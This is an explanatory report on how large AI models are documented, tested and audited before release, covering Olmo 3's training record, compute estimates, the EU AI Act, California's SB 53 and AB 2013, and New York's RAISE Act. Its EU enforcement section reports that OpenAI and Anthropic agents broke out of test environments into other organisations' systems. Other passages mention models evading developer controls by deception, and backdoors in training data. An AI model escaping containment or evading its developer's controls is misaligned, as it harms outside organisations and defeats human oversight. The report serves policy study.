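# Pre-deployment audits and training data documentation for large AI models

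## What is recorded and checked when a large model is trained

Pre-deployment audits and training data documentation are two ways of finding out what went into a large AI model, and what it can do, before the public can use it. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer sets these by training the program to predict the next piece of a text. A procedure compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Engineers choose the data and the method but do not program the resulting abilities directly, so they learn what the model can do mostly by testing it afterwards.

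Several laws and voluntary schemes ask developers to record what they trained a model on, to test it before release, and to let outsiders check both. A company's own staff may use the model for some time before it is released.

### From raw data to release

A training run is one continuous effort to fit a model's parameters to data. Most companies describe their runs only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published the data, code, logs and intermediate versions for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This release is a concrete example of a full record.

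Ai2's team began by gathering web pages, academic PDFs and other material and removing duplicates, which left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). From that pool they drew a mix of about 6 trillion for pretraining, repeating some of the better documents and leaving others out. A useful record of this stage covers the data the developer gathered, the data used for training, and the filtering code used to get from one to the other. Source names alone are not enough. Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documents for 41 releases of openly available models in *What Carries Forward?* and point out that naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, does not show which pages the developer selected or how it altered them.

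The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), then 35 days on 1,024. A pretraining run can produce a log of the prediction error at every step, a history of the hardware and its crashes, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), and has published 267 of them for one 16-layer model.

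Olmo 3 then went through two shorter training stages. In midtraining, it trained on 100 billion tokens that the team had picked for mathematics, code and general knowledge. After that, it trained on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two resulting models, so a proper record needs to show which models were merged as well as list the training data.

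A short training stage can affect a model more than a much longer one. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for successive checkpoints of an older Ai2 model, with one billion parameters, on a test built from how-to instructions. The score rose from 0.06 at step 20,000 to 1.59 at the end of pretraining, about 1.9 million steps in. After midtraining it was 6.39. This is one small model on one test, but it illustrates why people want both checkpoints and tests, because nobody could tell from the final score alone which stage produced the gain.

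The developer then trains this base model to answer requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to imitate or pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some attempts (a correct sum, or code that passes its checks), and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. The records worth having here are the examples, the task prompts and the scoring rule, as well as the abandoned training runs, since Ai2 ran each of these stages several times with different settings.

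A training log that stops at the end of pretraining now leaves out a good deal, because later stages can greatly improve a model's abilities. A few years ago, these stages could be treated as minor refinements. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the fine-tuned version did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Ettinger and colleagues, however, saw gains at each later stage in their reasoning model. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 80.6 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, while the previous Ai2 model of the same size scored 4.6. The two models' earlier training data also differed, so the later stages cannot be credited with the whole difference.

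Test records should include the scores and what is needed to interpret them: the questions, the exact checkpoint, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it got. During internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it in-house, access logs can record who used it, from what date, for which tasks and with what permissions. At release there is usually a public document, and later a version history. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside checks should also cover internal deployment, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. It also reports that companies frequently update released systems without having outside assessors check them again, so a file completed on release day can be out of date within weeks.

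### Training compute

Regulators want a number that is available early, ideally before a model exists to test. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a rule of thumb gives it:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

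For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes that a model belongs in its stricter class, and well below the 10^26 threshold in several US texts. The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. An error of that size would not put this model below the EU threshold, since 30% less is still about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

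The Commission also allows operations to be counted from hardware use: number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × the share of that peak the chips actually reached. The two methods are a decent check on each other. For Olmo 3's pretraining, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Ai2's chip counts and days, combined with the peak speed and 50% utilisation in the Commission's worked example for the same type of chip, give about 1.7 × 10^24. The figures agree only if the chips averaged around 30% of their peak, which seems plausible because the team's days include crashes and restarts. Logs of real utilisation are worth keeping because an outsider with only chip-hours, assuming 50%, would have overestimated the total by more than half.

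What to include in a model's compute total is partly a matter of convention. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, although the simple formula omits it. It excludes compute used for testing, failed experiments, and training a larger parent model whose outputs a smaller one learns from (distillation). Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from compute that is not in its total. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Effective compute, which also accounts for better methods and data, is an attempt to fix part of this problem.

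### Documentation, evaluation and audit

Documentation is what the developer writes down about training, such as Ai2's account of the chips and days it used. It may be public or confidential, and a reader who cannot check it has to trust the developer.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a simulated bar exam, and it scored 298 out of 400, around the top tenth of human candidates. Outsiders also run evaluations. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

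An audit is a check, by someone outside the developer's own team, of whether the developer's claims are accurate and its tests and controls are as described. Unlike an evaluator, who starts from the model, an auditor starts from a claim, such as a training compute figure, which the auditor would compare with the cluster's logs. For example, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed a report in which the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, and add that auditing in their full sense does not exist yet. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so the classification is not a fully independent judgment of the review's quality.

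The case for audits, on top of the other two, is that companies can't publish everything, because some details are legitimately confidential, and that a company racing to release a product is badly placed to judge whether its own precautions suffice. How much an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what the company lets them see.

### What the rules are meant to find out

Five questions recur, and they call for different evidence:

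- Does the model have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon or break into a network? Only tests can settle this. Records support a forecast at best. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a coding benchmark from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and predicted it well. It also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict, including one task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.
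- Where did the data come from, and was the developer entitled to use them? Only data records can answer this. A model that recites a long passage gives away that the passage was probably in its training data, but a model that recites nothing proves little, and no test of outputs will turn up a licence.
- Did the training data contain the test questions or their answers (contamination)? This takes data records and tests together.
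- Do the safeguards work, for example the refusals and filters that should stop misuse? Only tests can tell, preferably by people who are trying hard to get round them, on the system that customers will actually receive.
- Does the company follow its own safety policy? Neither data records nor model tests are enough. Someone has to look at how the company made its decisions, through governance records, compute allocation and interviews with staff, and this is where audits have the most to add.

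Checking for contamination requires both the training data and the model's test scores, because overlap alone does not establish that a score is inflated. The investigator uses the data to find the overlapping questions, then scores the model again without them. OpenAI did this for the exams it gave GPT-4 and reported the lower of the two scores. While checking other benchmarks, it found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training set, and it dropped the BIG-bench results. An outside tester without access to the training data could not have checked this directly.

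The later stages of training make the problem worse. Ettinger and colleagues describe earlier work on reinforcement learning with models whose midtraining data outsiders could not inspect. If that data included the benchmark, spurious rewards could work as well as correct ones, and researchers could credit a new training method with an improvement that came from leaked answers. Ai2 was able to remove the overlap from its own experiments because it had a complete record of the training data. Such records are rare. Of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined, none met their criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data, though some developers had reported checks on selected benchmarks.

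A test can also reveal a sudden improvement, but people need the training records to work out whether it came from more compute, different data, a new method or leaked test questions.

### Datasheets, model cards and the GPT-4 report

The practice of documenting models predates the laws. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators answer questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill them in, because the questions were partly meant to make the creators think. They also stated that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

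*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public dataset documentation was most complete on uses and least complete on collection and processing. A regulator would need the collection and processing details to trace where data came from.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model, with nine sections and test results for different groups of people. Their examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, both much narrower than a general-purpose model. They already warned that the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", and asked for a minimum of detail in that case.

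In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long technical report and a separate account of its risks. OpenAI disclosed that the training data included public and licensed material, but gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute or how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. In the same passage it committed to independent auditing and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the major developers, still listed training data and training compute among the subjects companies were most opaque about.

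## What European Union law requires

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document how they trained and tested those models. Such a company is legally a "provider", which means whoever develops a model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers do not need permission to release a model. They document it themselves, publish a summary of the training data and, if the model is among the most advanced, test it for serious risks. The European Commission can later demand the evidence and fine providers that do not comply.

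A provider's duties depend mostly on how much compute was used to train its model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Narrow models are excluded, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The larger Olmo 3 model would count as general-purpose but fall well below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk if it is as capable as the leading models.

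A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules. This notice may well be the first official sign of a large new training run, because companies have to reserve chips in advance and so usually know the approximate total compute before training ends. The notice indicates only the amount of compute, and the provider may argue in it that the model is less capable than that amount suggests. The stricter duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

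### The technical file

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider to write technical documentation on its model and keep it up to date. The documentation is confidential, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, can ask for it. National authorities can obtain it through the AI Office when they need it for their own work.

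Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents:

- a general description: the intended tasks, the use policy, the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence;
- the design of the model and of its training, with the main choices and the reasons for them;
- the data for training, testing and validation: their type and origin, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, how many data points there were, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources and biases;
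- the training compute, the training time and the energy consumption, which the provider may estimate from the compute if it did not measure it.

For systemic-risk models, the annex also requires a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and later adaptations such as fine-tuning.

A regulator with this file would know roughly how much compute and data went into a model and why the developer built it as it did. That is much more than the public learned about GPT-4. But the annex does not list checkpoints, training logs or scores at intermediate stages, so a provider could meet the minimum without recording which stage of training produced a gain. The provider also writes the file itself, and nobody outside the company has to check it before it goes to the AI Office. The Commission has the power to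 set common methods for measuring compute and energy, which would at least make the figures comparable between companies.

Article 53 requires a second, shorter document for companies that build products on the model. It covers the model's capabilities and limitations, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of its data. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to produce either document if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary.

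### The public training-data summary

Article 53 requires providers to make public a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, sets the format and is meant as a common minimum.

The template's first part identifies the provider and the model, and gives the kinds of training data (text, images and so on), the approximate size of each, and the latest date of collection. The second part lists the sources. The provider names the large public datasets it used, describes private and licensed ones in general terms, and states whether it trained on its users' data or on synthetic data. For data it scraped from the web, it describes its crawlers and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken (small companies can list fewer).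 The third part covers processing, mainly how the provider respected rights holders' requests not to use their work and removed illegal content.

A newspaper can use the completed template to find out whether a developer scraped its website heavily, but not whether a particular article is in the training data, because the template requires detail only down to the level of domains and datasets.

The summary is less useful for explaining a change in capability. Providers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data would be in the same band as a dataset a thousand times smaller. A company could train its next model on five times as much text and still report the same band. The summary also has no field for overlap between training data and test questions, so readers cannot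 use it to determine whether contamination inflated a score.

The summary covers later training stages as well as pretraining. If the provider trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary, normally every six months. These updates should make some changes in data sources visible, such as the first use of customer conversations.

### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the original text, adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other attacks.

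The requirements in Article 55 are rather general, and a separate document supplies the detail. The article does not name the dangerous abilities to test for, set a pass mark, or give a date by which the tests must be complete. It also does not require anyone outside the company to run them, so it does not by itself make an audit mandatory.

### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts chaired the drafting. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission says most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed.

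The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the Act's two lists in one questionnaire and marks who may see each answer. For example, the authorities can get the number of parameters to two significant digits, while companies building on the model get a range. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years, which would let an investigator compare successive versions of the same model.

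For systemic-risk models, signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report. It contains their risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It also describes how the model's capabilities, training method and data differ from those of the company's earlier models. This comparison is the closest thing in the EU rules to a direct account of a capability jump. Unlike the technical file, the report must be sent to the AI Office without a request. It is due by the time the model reaches the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report about three weeks after the model's public release.

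The Act and the Code together divide the information as follows. "No" means only that the rules do not require disclosure, and providers may still publish more.

| Information | Public | Companies building on the model | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of training data, main public datasets, most-scraped domains | Yes | Yes, in the public summary | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes | On request |
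| Number of parameters | No | As a range | To two digits, on request |
| Number of data points; design choices and reasons | No | No | On request |
| Training compute, training time, energy | No | No | On request |
| Full test results (systemic-risk models) | No | No | On request, and in the model report |
| Safety and Security Model Report (signatories) | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The same summary | In full, around release |

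The Code also goes beyond Article 55 on outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it with their own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its reasoning text and a version with few safety measures. Testers who see only the finished product could miss dangerous capabilities that the model's refusals hide.

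A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is when the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

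The exception for similar models matters more for detecting capability jumps. To use it, the company has to show, among other things, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant light benchmarks. A model that had improved sharply should not qualify. But the company chooses and runs the benchmarks itself. They could miss a real jump if they are so easy that both models score near the maximum, or if they do not cover the ability that has improved.

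Under the Code, signatories commit to running lighter evaluations during development, usually automated ones, at points they define in advance by time, compute, development stage or level of access. A company might test a model's hacking ability each time training compute doubles and again before giving its own engineers access. Each signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. An investigator with both records could compare the forecast with measurements taken during development, which is close to what is needed to notice a sudden improvement. The main limitation is that the company chooses the test points and does not have to send each result to the AI Office as it comes in. A sharp improvement between two test points, or in the last stage of reinforcement learning, could go unmeasured until the full assessment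 before release.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's own further training never creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). All development after the start of the large pretraining run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle, before and after release. A provider that added a reinforcement-learning stage and made a model much better at mathematics or hacking would therefore have to update the model's existing documentation. Signatories of the Code would also have to revise the model report if they had reason to think the earlier risk assessment no longer held. For their most capable models, they normally update the report every six months even without such a reason.

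Another company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document the change and the new data. For the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute example, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning all of that model's parameters on a billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the one-third threshold.

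The law firm DLA Piper objects in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it has seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The objection is quite plausible, because Olmo 3 improved in its later training stages even though its midtraining was less than 2% as long as its pretraining. The one-third rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model more dangerous.

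### The powers in force since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only work with providers informally, receiving their documents and holding technical discussions about their risk assessments. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel them to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a Lawfare article, describes these powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information and escalates.

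Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine for that alone.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

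*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access evaluators can get. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would help keep their test questions out of the provider's next training set. This is far more access than a tester gets through the ordinary customer interface.

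Finding independent experts could be harder, because organisations tend to gain experience of testing advanced models by working with the companies that make them. When the Commission judges experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts do not automatically disqualify them.

Article 92 does not require the AI Office to evaluate any model, before or after release. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before opening formal proceedings. Under Article 93, it can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

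Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it has a right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision.

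The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, left these rules in place. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 53, 91, 92 or 101. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, including their duties under Article 55, began on the original date. The Omnibus did postpone the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

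### The first requests for information

The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. Accounts date these first requests to either 24 or 29 August. Borak's article is consistent with the 24th but was published too early for the 29th to be correct.

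The Commission wanted evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission also asked what access companies give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about recommendations is a good early one because a company can commission an outside test, announce it and then ignore the findings.

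The training questions concern the public summary, and a breach is easy to establish by checking whether the summary is on the provider's website. However, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so a missing summary for one of these models is not yet an infringement.

The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems during the summer. The scientific panel met on 9 October, and on its advice the AI Office sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By late November each company had received two requests, and the Commission had their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's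 *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since.

In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced formal proceedings, which are a distinct legal step toward a possible fine, although several headlines already call the matter an investigation.

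### Does the Act apply to a model still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence in the Act's definitions. Article 3(63) excludes from the term "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act's scope. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On this reading, a company would have no obligations under Article 55 for an accident with an unreleased model in its own laboratory.

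The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training is complete, and the Commission's guidelines include the period before release in a model's lifecycle. It would be odd for the law to require early notice of a model but not otherwise apply to it until release. A company could reply that "development" still has a purpose on the narrow reading, because after release a provider would have to deal with dangers that arose earlier, such as a backdoor planted in the training data.

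The AI Act may also apply to internal deployment. In its 2024 questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. A company whose staff in the EU used such a model every day might therefore be covered before any customer had access. The argument is weaker for staff elsewhere, because the Act defines putting a system into service by its use in the Union, and weaker still for a model that is only being tested.

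A Commission official took a position between the two readings in a reply to Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This position has practical appeal because the harm to outsiders is the same whether or not the model was on sale. Its legal basis is less clear, because the Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market. That normally means supplying it to someone, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The Act would also apply only after containment had failed, although the tests and precautions that Article 55 requires would have been most useful before then.

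The Commission may be able to avoid part of the question, because the exclusion covers only the period before release and would not protect a company if the model involved in an incident was already on sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that would still depend on the wider reading of Article 55. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. If the Commission fined either company and the company appealed, the Court of Justice of the European Union could cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and would probably have to decide when a provider's duties begin.

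## What law in the United States requires

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Congress has not required developers to document large models, test them before release or let outsiders check them, so the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced models. The three laws share most of their wording and mainly concern the developer's safety policy and whether the developer follows it. California also has a law on training data, AB 2013.

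The three state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total. The threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk, and the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would fall below it. With the same 15 trillion training tokens, a dense model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

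The laws also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

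### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

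California's statute lets each company decide which tests to run and what level of ability is dangerous. The state can seek a penalty if a company violates the framework it has published. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the document that companies often publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

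The report would not be much help to someone investigating a capability jump, because it does not have to include the training compute, the training data or any scores from earlier checkpoints. The company must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it sets the criteria for "substantially" in its own framework. If reinforcement learning made a released model much better at hacking, the company would use those criteria to decide whether it had to publish a new report.

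SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The state could learn from them about a dangerous new ability before a model is released, if the company had looked for that ability and judged it relevant to catastrophic risk.

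Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is quite narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. An AI agent might escape from a test environment and break into another company's servers, but injure nobody and cause less than $1 billion of damage. Its developer would have to report this only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Some escapes would meet these conditions, but an escape through an unsecured connection might not.

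California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must disclose how far they were involved, but a company that used none does not appear to break the law. The state relies instead on whistleblower protection and a ban on materially false statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a sudden improvement during a training run might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

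Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU can fine a large company.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Verification under SB 53 is still weak, because the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries but has no power under the statute to test a model or demand the results behind a summary. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need better capacity for evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents.

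### AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

AB 2013 covers many more companies because it has no 10^26 threshold. It applies to generative AI systems and services, and substantial modifications to them, released since the start of 2022 and publicly available to Californians, according to a legislative digest published by CalMatters. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to describe their training data on their websites.

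The description must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court ruling on the law reported in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected the data, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

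This requirement has much the same limitation as the EU's public summary. An illustrator could learn which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The summary of an improved model might list a new data source, but a high-level description would not show how much that source contributed to the improvement.

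The AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models and now goes by the name SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out its three arguments:

- The law forces the company to speak, and does so because of its viewpoints, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Disclosing trade secrets destroys their value, so the law takes the company's property.
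- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of California's AI training data law against xAI while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker cautions in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional.

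xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to how they will rule, but these ones favored California.

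The main question in the free-speech argument is how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, a standard few disclosure laws would meet. Bernal used an intermediate standard, under which the state must show a valid interest in the information. California wants an even easier test, arguing that consumers need accurate information when they choose a product.

A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, because they all compel companies to publish documents. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. The risk outside the western states is less direct than Transformer's headline suggests, because courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

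### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the first version's duties were broad and not specific enough, and the amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

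The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same published framework, transparency report and confidential summaries of internal risk as SB 53. Some descriptions of the law still give figures that are not in the amended text, such as a $100 million compute cost threshold.

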